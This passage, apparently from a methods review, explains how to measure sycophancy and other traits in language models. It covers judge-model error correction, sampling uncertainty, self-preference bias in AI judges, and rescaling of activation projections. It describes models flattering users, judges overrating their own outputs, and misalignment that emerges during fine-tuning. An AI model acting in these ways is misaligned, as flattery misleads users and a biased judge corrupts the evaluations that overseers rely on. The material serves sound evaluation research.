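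Some responses give no evidence either way, for instance because the model declined to answer. Hunter and colleagues had the judge first rate how informative each response was about the trait, and dropped those scoring below 50. This is sensible, but it changes the denominator. Suppose models A and B each give 20 sycophantic responses to 200 prompts, and B declines to answer 80 of them. Both models' rates are 10 percent over all prompts, but B's is 16.7 percent over informative responses. Either figure is defensible as long as researchers also report how many responses they dropped for each model.

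### Sampling error

If 20 of 200 independent responses show the trait, the behavior rate is 10 percent. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.021, or about 2 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 6 to 14 percent. The standard interpretation, given in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), is that the questions are a sample from a larger, unseen population.

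This interval assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation for averages of many independent observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred data points, because the intervals then usually understate the uncertainty badly. For example, if none of 200 responses shows the trait, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a true rate of 1.5 percent would produce the same result about one time in twenty. Intervals computed from the exact binomial distribution avoid this problem.

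The responses also have to be independent. Putting 40 prompts to a model five times each yields 200 responses too, but a prompt that draws flattery once will probably draw it again. *GYROval* (2026) gives the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the loss. The variance grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. With *n* = 5 and ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3. The standard error rises from 2.1 to 3.7 points, and the 200 responses are worth only about 67 independent ones.

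A simple remedy is to average the responses to each prompt and compute the standard error from those averages. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, instead estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing prompts at random, each with all its responses. Prompts that share a template or topic need the same treatment. None of this changes the estimated rate. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political slant in which up to 2,700 invented biographies answered the same 116 survey questions, allowing for the repetition changed the standard errors but not the estimates. The study's main conclusions held, but other studies' conclusions might not.

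For a fixed number of responses, sampling more prompts is better than repeating each prompt more times. Repeats are worthwhile when researchers need each prompt's own rate, such as when they fit calibration curves or look for prompts that work differently in different models.

For claims about models in general, the relevant sample size is the number of models. *GYROval* warns that the usual methods for clustered data need about 50 clusters (here, models). With only 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5 percent false alarm rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent.

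### What sharing the prompts buys

When two models answer the same prompts, researchers can subtract their results prompt by prompt, which removes variation that arises because some prompts are more provocative than others. Suppose model A is sycophantic on 56 of 200 prompts (28 percent) and model B on 40 (20 percent). If they had answered separate sets of 200 prompts, the standard error of the 8-point gap would be 4.3 points, and the 95 percent interval would include zero.

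Now suppose both models answered the same 200 prompts. Both were sycophantic on 32 prompts, only A on 24, only B on 8 and neither on 136. The difference is 1 on 24 prompts, −1 on 8 and 0 on the rest, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval from about 2.6 to 13.4. The gap is still 8 points, but the interval now excludes zero. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), sharing prompts gives this gain in precision when the two models' results are positively correlated across questions. That seems likely for most traits, since a prompt that invites flattery from one model tends to invite it from another.

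Detecting a small difference between two models' rates takes many prompts, even with pairing. The standard formula gives about 680 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10 and 15 percent when the two models' prompts are unrelated. Sharing prompts lowers that number, and *evalci* includes a simulation that estimates how many are needed when prompt difficulty is common to both models.

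### Correcting for the judge's errors

More prompts won't fix a judge that makes systematic mistakes. Two numbers describe a yes-or-no judge. Sensitivity is the share of trait-showing responses that it marks as showing the trait, and specificity is the share of the others that it correctly leaves unmarked. The marked responses are a mixture of correct marks and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

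Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does step by step, gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

If the observed rate is 20 percent and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, the corrected rate is 0.15/0.85 = 17.6 percent with a specificity of 0.95, but 0.05/0.75 = 6.7 percent with a specificity of 0.85. In the second case, the raw rate makes the behavior look three times as common as it is. Specificity matters this much because most responses don't show the trait, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false positives. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that raw rates are too high when the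 true rate is below a crossover point and too low when it is above. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the crossover is at a true rate of 60 percent.

Researchers estimate the two numbers from responses that both people and the judge have labeled. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, it identified 61 of the 70 similar ones (0.871) and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others (0.968). The study then corrected GPT-5.4's counts over 65,704 pairs and stated that this assumes the same error rates throughout.

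The correction adds uncertainty. With 200 test responses and 100 human-labeled responses of each kind, the corrected 6.7 percent has a standard error of nearly 6 points, compared with less than 3 for the uncorrected 20 percent. The corrected estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate. The wider interval is still better than a narrow one around the wrong value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, 95 percent intervals from raw judge labels almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals did so about 95 percent of the time.

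Since people have to label some responses anyway, the rate can also be estimated from their labels alone. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when using a judge improves on that estimate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can label an unlimited number of responses for free, both must exceed about 85 percent when the true rate is 50 percent, and about 93 percent when it is 10 percent. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. When the trait is rare and the judge is only moderately accurate, a few hundred human labels may give a better estimate.

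### Errors that differ between models

A judge with the same error rates on two models will distort the size of the gap between them, and one whose error rates differ between the models can create a gap where none exists. Suppose A and B are both truly sycophantic 10 percent of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both but a specificity of 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B. The observed rates are 13.5 and 22.5 percent, and the 9-point gap is entirely due to the additional false positives for B.

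Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found something worse in real data. He compared how often Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, correctly, and had two other models judge their answers. Because the exam has an answer key, he could check the judges. These are the gaps he found in biology, in percentage points, with positive numbers favoring Gemma 3:

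| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw labels ranked the wrong model higher, with 95 percent intervals that excluded zero. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates made this worse, because the judges were far less accurate on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance, was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but produced intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++, which starts from each model's human-labeled average and uses the judge's labels only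 to refine it, ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap.

The judges did better in mathematics, where the two models were nearly tied, with a true gap of 0.3 points. The raw labels still showed Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judges labeled the two models, so the lack of a clear difference doesn't rule out a false gap when models are close.

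Errors in trait studies could well be smaller, because marking biology answers requires knowing biology, and spotting flattery may be easier. But the same remedy applies and is not very expensive. Researchers can have people label a sample of responses from each model, then report sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

### How good are the judges?

Few trait studies report their judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lu and colleagues compared their harmfulness judge, DeepSeek-V3, with one human evaluator on 200 samples and found 91.6 percent agreement. Overall agreement is a poor measure of accuracy on a rare behavior, since a judge that never marks anything agrees with people 98 percent of the time when the true rate is 2 percent. The low rates on plain questions are reassuring, because a judge that found harm in only 0.5 percent of one model's responses can't have wrongly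 flagged more than that. But its specificity might be quite different on responses written in the voice of a harmful character, which are presumably harder to judge.

Hunter and colleagues relied on one judge, GPT-5.6-luna, and had a second, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescore 1,200 responses, 50 for each trait. The rank correlation between the judges was 0.92 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 across traits. A rank correlation can't detect a constant offset, however. If one judge scores every response 20 points higher than the other, the correlation is still perfect, but the behavior rates at a cutoff of 50 may be very different. Two language models may also make the same errors, and the comparison with people was limited to spot checks.

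A better documented problem is that judges favor their own responses. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as judges of one another, using yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. For criteria that a response had failed, they measured how often the judge wrongly passed it, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for responses from unrelated models. On a coding benchmark, most judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, but it was 97 percent accurate there, so this is a ratio of small error rates. On a benchmark of simple instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only a few were clearly above it.

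On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges, while Llama 4 Maverick scored itself more harshly than it scored others. Pombal and colleagues found the bias strongest for criteria that count against a response and for topics such as communication, and weaker for accuracy. This suggests the bias would also be strong for sycophancy, where the judge looks for a fault in how the model communicates. Taking the majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Asking a judge to pick the better of two responses made the bias much worse.

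Excluding a model from judging itself is therefore necessary but not always sufficient. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favor models that are from their own family or function similarly, and that part of this preference may come from text that is more predictable to the judge. Family doesn't explain all judge bias, since both of Fiedler's judges, one of them a Gemma model, underrated Gemma 3 in biology.

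Judges also respond to style. *Who Judges Matters* lists a preference for longer answers among the earliest known biases. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the true label, and they point out that length and style can break this assumption. If a judge raises false alarms on 5 percent of short responses and 15 percent of long ones, and A writes short responses while B writes long ones, the result is the invented 9-point gap above. Researchers can check for this by computing specificity separately for short and long responses in the human-labeled sample.

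### Prompts that test different things in different models

Even with a perfect judge and unlimited prompts, a response alone may not show whether a model is being sycophantic or is ignorant of the facts. Suppose a user gives the wrong date for an obscure treaty and asks the model to confirm it. Agreeing is sycophantic if the model has learned the right date, but a model that has never encountered the treaty can give the same response, word for word, out of ignorance.

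Test makers call it differential item functioning when two groups with the same overall level have different chances of giving a certain answer to one question. It appears to be common when language models take exams. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how hard questions were for models in English and in other languages, after correcting for overall differences between languages. On average, difficulty shifted significantly for 48.3 percent of questions in a set of grade-school mathematics problems and 31.8 percent in the knowledge exam MMLU, where the figure for Swahili was 69 percent. Across both tests, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on a question of medium difficulty. These results compare translations of the same exam questions, so they don't show whether trait prompts would shift less or more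 between models from different developers.

To check a prompt set, researchers can compare each prompt's gap with the typical gap. Suppose A's log-odds of sycophancy exceed B's by 1 on most prompts. On one prompt, 50 responses from each model give rates of 20 percent for A and 50 percent for B, which is a gap of −1.4. The prompt is 2.4 units out of line, with a standard error of about 0.45, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (Across 200 prompts, though, a test at the 5 percent level will flag about ten by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter.)

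If half the prompts favor one model for irrelevant reasons, the check misses the bias because it has become part of the typical gap. Researchers usually remove the flagged prompts, recompute the gap and test again, but that only helps when most of the set is sound. The screening by Hunter and colleagues doesn't address this problem, because it used reference answers rather than answers from the models under study.

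A flag also doesn't prove that a prompt is bad. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used language models to predict differential functioning from the wording of 42,180 school test questions, and found that many of the words that predicted it belonged to minor topics the test makers had included on purpose. A sycophancy set may contain prompts about poetry on which one model really is more flattering, and deleting them would remove part of the difference researchers want to measure. It is better to read the flagged prompts, drop those with an irrelevant cause such as missing knowledge, and report each model's rate with and without the dropped prompts.

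## Standardizing projections within each model

Collecting judged behavior takes a lot of resources. It takes fewer to compare two models' projections by rescaling each model's readings using only that model's activations. Researchers have several formulas for this, and the choice of formula can change which model has the higher reading.

In the earlier example, the sycophancy reading is 6 in model A and 40 in model B. Trait-avoiding responses average 2 in A and 35 in B, while trait-showing responses average 7 in A and 85 in B. If the trait directions were computed from these responses, then *b* has length 5 in A and 50 in B, because the length of a mean difference is the gap between the two means. The remaining figures are also invented. The activations behind the two readings have lengths of 40 in A and 200 in B. On a reference set of ordinary prompts, readings have a mean *m* of 4 and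 an SD of 2 in A, and a mean of 36 and an SD of 2 in B. The most extreme prompts researchers could write gave readings from −2 to 8 in A and from 30 to 100 in B.

| Rescaling | Formula | One unit | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit vector | *s* = *a*·*b* / ‖*b*‖ | One unit of activation length | 6 | 40 |
| Squared length | *a*·*b* / ‖*b*‖² | The gap between trait-avoiding and trait-showing means | 1.2 | 0.8 |
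| Cosine | *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖) | Perfect alignment with the trait direction | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| z-score | (*s* − *m*) / SD | One SD of the reference readings | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the maximum | *s* / *s*max | The highest reading from an extreme prompt | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Position in the range | (*s* − *s*min) / (*s*max − *s*min) | The whole range | 0.80 | 0.14 |

A scores higher on three of these scales, and B scores higher on the other three. Multiplying all of a model's activations by ten would multiply its unit-vector reading by ten and leave the other five scores unchanged. Adding the same amount to all of a model's readings would change every score except the z-score and the position in the range. None of the formulas uses information about how the models behave.

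### Units based on the trait direction

Projecting onto a unit vector removes only the effect of the trait direction's length. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* to track eight reasoning styles, such as planning and verifying, token by token in four models. It works for comparing moments within one response, since the layer and model stay fixed, but not for comparing models whose activations differ in size.

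Dividing by the squared length also removes the overall size of the activations. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used this formula to show chatbot users six trait scores for Llama-3.1-8B, updated at every turn. They chose it to make scores more comparable across traits whose vectors differ in length. A rise of 1 means the activation has moved the full distance between the trait-avoiding and trait-showing means.

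It is tempting to read a score of 0 as "avoids the trait" and 1 as "shows it", but the formula doesn't guarantee this. In the example, B's trait-avoiding responses score 35/50 = 0.7 and its trait-showing ones 1.7. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fixes the zero by measuring from the midpoint μ between the two means:

κ = 2(*a* − μ)·*b* / ‖*b*‖²

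The trait-avoiding mean is now at −1 and the trait-showing mean at 1. A's reading becomes 0.6 and B's −0.8. Braun adds that κ is meaningful only if the model represents the behavior linearly and the trait direction approximates that representation well.

### Why vector length is not neutral

A trait direction is an average of many differences, one for each pair of opposite responses to the same question. If the differences all point the same way, the average is as long as a typical difference. If they point in various directions, they partly cancel and the average is shorter. When each difference has length *L* and the average cosine between two of them is *c*, the average over many pairs has a length of about

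*L*√*c*

Suppose the differences have length 10 in two models, with an average cosine of 0.64 in one and 0.09 in the other. The trait directions then have lengths of 8 and 3. Moving an activation 6 units along the trait direction raises the squared-length score by 0.75 in the first model and by 2 in the second. The model with the less consistent contrast gets the larger scores, even though its trait direction describes individual responses less well.

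Braun found this pattern across 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using questions with two possible answers. When he divided the length of each individual difference by the length of the average vector, the ratios were visibly higher for behaviors that were hard to steer, as cancellation would produce. When he divided by the mean length of the individual differences instead, the distributions looked much the same for all behaviors. Behaviors that were easier to steer had longer average vectors both because their individual differences canceled less and because those differences were longer to begin with.

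This evidence comes from one layer of one older model, but the cancellation is arithmetic and will occur in any model. Researchers can check for it by reporting the length of the average vector as a share of the mean length of the differences. In the example, the shares are 0.8 and 0.3. A large gap between two models' shares suggests that their squared-length scores have different units.

The extraction prompts also affect a vector's direction. Braun compared seven ways of writing them, with or without instructions, worked examples and a prefilled answer. For the same behavior, the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Comparing two models therefore requires extracting their vectors in the same way.

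### Dividing by the activation's own length

Cosine similarity removes the lengths of both the activation and the trait direction, so it corrects for the growth of the residual norm across layers. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) computed both cosines and unit-vector projections for the same responses at all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B. The model had a hidden habit of switching to French. It described the habit in English in 18 of the responses and wrote 97 entirely in French. The projections grew roughly exponentially with depth, which they attribute to growing norms. The cosines separated the two groups perfectly at every layer.

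Cosine has a cost, because it also depends on the part of the activation that has nothing to do with the trait. If that part has length *p*, the cosine is

*s* / √(*s*² + *p*²)

With *p* = 40, projections of 20, 40 and 80 give cosines of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89, so each doubling adds less than the one before. If *p* doubles to 80 while the projection stays at 40, the cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.45, although the activation is just as far along the trait direction. Comparing models by cosine therefore assumes that the unrelated part has about the same size relative to the trait in both.

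Dividing by one fixed length per model avoids the bend. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, where they fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on narrow datasets such as bad medical advice. At regular points in training, they averaged each model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and projected the average onto seven trait directions, including one for sycophancy. They then subtracted the same model's projection from before fine-tuning and divided the difference by the length of the model's mean activation before fine-tuning. Those lengths differed about 80-fold between models.

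A score of 0.1 on this scale means a drift of 10 percent of the original length. Subtracting the starting value removes any constant offset, so zero means no change since training began. A 10 percent drift may not change behavior equally in all four models, and Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate monitor for each one.

### A few very large entries

Any formula that uses activation norms is sensitive to outliers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found activation entries far larger than the rest in models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi, MPT and Falcon families. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) says they act like built-in constants that concentrate the model's attention on certain tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced their origin in six models to a single entry in the input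 to one feed-forward component. When that entry passes a certain level, the component's output contains massive values. At tokens where this happens, the residual norm may depend more on that entry than on anything related to the trait.

Suppose an activation has one entry of 100, its other entries together have length 10, and its projection on the trait direction is 5. If the trait direction has no component in the large entry, the cosine between the activation and the trait direction is 5/100.5, or about 0.05. Without the large entry, the projection would still be 5, but the cosine would be 5/10, or 0.5. Two models that differed only in this outlier would therefore have cosines that differ by a factor of about ten.

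Outliers can also distort the projection itself. If a unit-length trait direction has a weight of 0.05 on the entry of 100, that entry adds 5 to the reading, as much as everything else combined. When the large value is the same in every response, it shifts all the readings equally, and z-scores remove the shift. But massive activations occur at particular tokens, including digits such as "0" and "2" in Llama 2 70B, so a response's average can depend on how many of those tokens it contains.

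*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split the cosine similarity between two activations into the contribution of each dimension and found that a few "rogue" dimensions supplied most of the total. In GPT-2, an extreme case, a single coordinate holds 41 percent of the variance, and two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996, according to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026). These results concern similarities between texts. A trait direction should be less affected, because subtracting one average from another cancels whatever both sides share, but the subtraction doesn't remove the rogue dimensions from the activation length in the denominator.

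The usual remedy is to subtract a mean activation before computing the cosine. Kutsyk and Zieliński did this at each layer when they used cosines in training. Researchers can also leave out the tokens with massive activations, or compute the scores with and without the largest dimensions and check whether the comparison between models changes.

### Standard deviations of a reference set

A z-score takes both its zero point and its unit from a reference set. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, used such a unit in five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They studied how parts of a model influence one another on different tasks, so their directions stood for tasks rather than traits. They shifted one component's output by two standard deviations in each direction and measured the response of later components, also in standard deviations.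 They compared models by the angle between each model's patterns of influence on two tasks. Multiplying all of a model's influence values by a constant would not change this angle.

The standard deviation includes all variation along the trait direction, whether or not it comes from the trait. If the trait contributes an SD of 3 and unrelated topics and wording contribute an independent SD of 4, the total is √(9 + 16) = 5. A shift of 6 then has a z-score of 1.2, compared with 2 without the unrelated variation. A noisy trait direction therefore makes z-scores smaller, whereas inconsistent contrast pairs make squared-length scores larger, so the two methods can err in opposite ways for the same model.

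Sampling error is easier to control. With 50 independent reference prompts and roughly bell-shaped readings, the mean has a standard error of 0.14 SD and the estimated SD is typically off by about 10 percent. With 500 prompts, these figures fall to 0.04 SD and 3 percent.

When researchers compare several traits at once, they can also remove the correlations between them. This is called whitening. If **s** is a list of trait readings with mean **m** and covariance matrix Σ, the whitened readings are

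Σ^(−1/2) (**s** − **m**)

Whitened projections are uncorrelated over the reference set, and each has an SD of 1. Herrmann and colleagues whitened their projections before ranking the eight reasoning styles in each paragraph, then checked the rankings against labels that another model had assigned from the text. Their measure is 1 when the labeled style always ranks first, and random ranking gives 0.34. The whitened projections scored between 0.35 and 0.54. Ranking the styles by how common they were, without using the activations, did better in two of the four models. The labels may be part of the problem, since one paragraph can involve planning and verifying at once. Still, readings on a common numerical scale did not reliably show which style was most prominent in the text.

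### Extreme prompts as endpoints

Researchers can also define the unit by the strongest reading they can produce. Karny and colleagues (2025) did this to display eight traits of Llama-3.2-3B on one chart. For each trait, they had Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts asking for the trait "at the highest degree possible" and 25 asking for its opposite, each one to five sentences long. They divided positive scores by the highest score from these prompts and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest, so the results ran from −1 to 1. Before this step, they had divided each score by the length of its trait vector a second time, but this didn't change the final result because the same factor appears in both the score and the extreme.

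The endpoints depend on the length and number of the prompts. Shorter prompts tended to give larger scores, so the extremes probably came from short ones, and a longer system prompt with the same meaning would get a smaller share of the maximum. If readings follow a bell curve around zero, the highest of 25 is on average about 2.0 SD above zero and the highest of 100 is about 2.5, so using 100 prompts instead of 25 would lower every positive score by about a fifth.

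The formula also keeps the raw zero point, which can mislead when a model's readings are all positive. In the example, B's trait-avoiding responses average 35 and its maximum is 100, so a typical honest response would appear as 35 percent sycophantic. Positive and negative scores also have different units unless the two extremes are equally far from zero. These flaws are modest on a chart that only compares traits within one model.

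Comparing models with the formula assumes that asking for "the highest degree possible" produces equally extreme behavior in each. Suppose one model follows this instruction fully and reaches a reading of 8, while another resists it and reaches only 4. An ordinary reading of 3 is then 38 percent of the first model's maximum and 75 percent of the second's, so the model that resists sycophancy looks more sycophantic. Ma and colleagues have a judge score the responses at both ends of the scale, so they don't need to assume that the behavior there is equally extreme across models.

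### Position among many roles

Lu and colleagues used a wider range of endpoints. They took the vectors for all the roles each model had acted out and found the principal components, the axes along which the vectors vary most. They then placed the model's default assistant on each axis, scaled from 0 for the lowest role to 1 for the highest. The first component runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default was only 0.03 from the consultant end. On the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the midpoint.

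This method doesn't require anyone to write a perfect "maximum" prompt, but the range still depends on two roles, the lowest and the highest. Adding or removing one extreme role can shift the positions of the others. Percentile ranks would be less sensitive to any single role, but they would lose the distances between roles.

The roles also differed between models. Lu and colleagues kept a role only if the model had acted it out in at least ten responses, and they made separate vectors for full and partial role-play. This left 377 to 463 vectors per model. If a model refuses the most extreme roles, its range shrinks and its default is closer to one end of that range, even if the default itself is unchanged.

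The axes also don't all match across models. The ordering of roles on the first component was very similar in all three models, with every pairwise correlation above 0.92. On the third component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to either of theirs. A position of 0.3 on the third component therefore refers to different traits in Gemma and Llama, and no choice of endpoints could make the two positions comparable.

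### Does a reference set mean the same thing in every model?

All these methods assume that the reference set, or the pair of endpoints, corresponds to the same behavior in every model. For z-scores on the logistic curve, the trait's log-odds on the reference prompts must therefore have the same average and spread in both models.

The available evidence is against the assumption. In the two-answer test by Kelkar and colleagues, the rates at which Qwen and Gemma sided with the user differed by 24 percentage points, and setting both averages to zero would hide that difference. The default assistant isn't a neutral point either. Lu and colleagues found that the traits most similar to it included "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" in Qwen, and "strategic" and "patient" in Llama. Material designed to produce a behavior also may not produce it. One dataset that Nghiem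 and colleagues used, number sequences with sinister associations, was meant to make models broadly misaligned, but it had no such effect on any of their four models.

A change of reference set can reverse a ranking. Suppose researchers want to compare how models A and B respond to users who push back on a correct answer. The average reading is 8 in A and 50 in B. They could standardize against factual questions, against requests for feedback on the user's own writing, or against an equal mixture of both:

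| Reference set | A: mean, SD | B: mean, SD | z-score in A | z-score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 2, 2 | 30, 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Feedback requests | 6, 2 | 35, 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Equal mixture | 4, 2.8 | 32.5, 10.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

A scores higher when standardized against factual questions, and B scores higher when standardized against feedback requests or the mixture. The ranking reverses because A's readings rise by two standard deviations between factual questions and feedback requests, while B's rise by only half of one. Each ranking correctly compares the models' distances from a particular reference, but neither shows which model gives in more often when users push back. A larger or more varied reference set wouldn't show this either, because its mean and SD would still depend on its mixture of prompts.

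The choice of reference responses mattered in Kutsyk and Zieliński's work. They trained a small add-on that gets a model to describe its hidden habits, and used a minimum cosine at each layer to keep the output in coherent English. They set these minimums once from steered responses and once from the response pairs that had produced the direction, and the two sets differed by about 0.11 on average. At the same point in training, the model described its French habit correctly and in English in 16.6 percent of responses with the minimums from steered responses, and in 4.2 percent with those from the response pairs. The comparison covers one behavior in one model, with the same direction both times.

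Researchers should therefore choose the reference set before they see the results, publish it, and repeat the comparison with at least one other plausible set. If the ranking reverses, it depends on the choice of reference set. If it holds, that is mildly reassuring, though the reference sets could all share the same bias.

### Claims that need no behavioral data

Within one model, all projections share a scale as long as the layer, token position and trait direction stay fixed. Researchers can therefore say that one response has a higher projection than another, that projections rose over a conversation, or that fine-tuning moved the model along a trait direction. Standardizing makes these statements easier to read but adds no information, because it changes only the zero point and the unit.

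Even these claims are about projections, and models with the same projection may behave differently. Nghiem and colleagues combined their seven traits into a main axis of drift and found two fine-tuned versions of Llama that had each moved about 0.49 along it. One gave misaligned answers 4.0 percent of the time and the other 29.2 percent. The full set of seven readings did distinguish them.

Standardized readings let researchers compare how far each model's readings are from its own average. In the last example, they can say that when users push back, A's readings are 3 SD above its own average on factual questions and B's are 2 SD above its own. They can't say that A is more sycophantic, because they don't know how sycophantic either model is on factual questions. They would have to judge both models' behavior to find out.

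## Mapping projections to judged behavior

Once a judge has scored each model's responses, researchers can fit each model with a calibration curve, a function that converts a projection into an expected behavior rate. Fitting each model separately accounts for differences in activation scale. If one model's activations are ten times larger than another's, its fitted slope is ten times smaller, and the predicted rates don't change.

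### Fitting and testing the curve

All the models answer the same prompts, and researchers record two things for each response, its projection and the judge's label. *proxymate* (2026), which covers ways to correct cheap proxy measurements, writes the function they are trying to estimate as

*m*(*s*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*)

Here *S* is a response's projection, and *Y* is 1 if the response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. *m*(*s*) is the share of responses with projection *s* that show the trait.

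One of the two standard ways to estimate the mapping is to fit the logistic curve described earlier, a method machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the usual practice of fitting the curve's slope and midpoint by maximum likelihood on held-out data. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the true curve only if that curve is logistic, which it isn't in a two-answer test with a floor near 50 percent.

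The other way is isotonic regression, which assumes only that the rate never falls as the projection rises. Suppose a researcher sorts 200 responses by projection into five bands of 40, and the rates from lowest to highest band are 5, 20, 15, 45 and 80 percent. The third rate is lower than the second, so the method pools those two bands and gives both 17.5 percent. The fitted curve is then a staircase with steps at 5, 17.5, 45 and 80 percent. (In practice the method starts from single responses and does this pooling many times.)

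According to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), the logistic curve needs less data but is biased when its shape is wrong, while isotonic regression can follow any rising curve but tends to fit noise in small samples. With a few hundred judged responses per model, it seems sensible to report the logistic curve and plot the isotonic fit beside it. If the two differ by more than the sampling error, the logistic shape is probably wrong.

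The curve then has to be tested on prompts that were not used to build the trait direction, choose the layer or fit the curve. All responses to a prompt should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the curve can appear accurate because it was fitted to other responses to the same prompts.

If the curve is well calibrated, about 30 percent of the responses to held-out prompts with a predicted chance near 30 percent should show the trait. The Brier score, a common summary of prediction error, is the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome (1 or 0). If 20 percent of responses show the trait, ignoring the projections and always predicting 20 percent gives a Brier score of 0.16. A curve that scores 0.15 reduces that error by only about 6 percent, so even if it is perfectly calibrated, it barely distinguishes responses that show the trait from those that don't.

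To compare models on new responses, researchers use the fitted curve to convert each projection to the probability that the judge would label the response as showing the trait, then report each model's average probability as its rate. The interval around this rate should come from resampling the prompts and refitting the curve each time, because the curve is also an estimate. Since the curve predicts the judge's labels, any errors in those labels carry over to the reported rate.

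### Readings before and after the response

Published work uses projections taken before the model starts to answer, which predict the response, and projections averaged over the finished response, which describe it. The two need separate curves relating projection to judged behavior.

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so its activations at that point can be used to predict its response. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) applies logistic regression to these activations to estimate the probability that the input will lead to a harmful response. The regression is trained on samples labeled harmful or benign, so it predicts behavior only as far as those labels match what the model would do.

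Random sampling limits how well a projection taken before the response can predict judged behavior. The same prompt can draw flattery on one run and honesty on the next, but the projection is the same both times. Suppose half the prompts have a 20 percent chance of drawing a sycophantic response and half have an 80 percent chance. Someone who knew every prompt's chance exactly would still guess right only 80 percent of the time. They would explain 36 percent of the variance in outcomes, because the chances have a variance of 0.09 and the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. This 36 percent ceiling equals ρ, the correlation between two responses to the same prompt in Kish's formula. A pre-response projection with an *R*² of 0.3 against single responses could therefore be close to the best possible.

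A projection averaged over the response isn't subject to this limit, since it can reflect how the response turned out. But it may reflect little more than the text itself. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) ran 1,652 human reference answers through Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and projected the activations onto seven trait directions. Those projections describe advice that people wrote, so they aren't evidence of how Olmo would behave.

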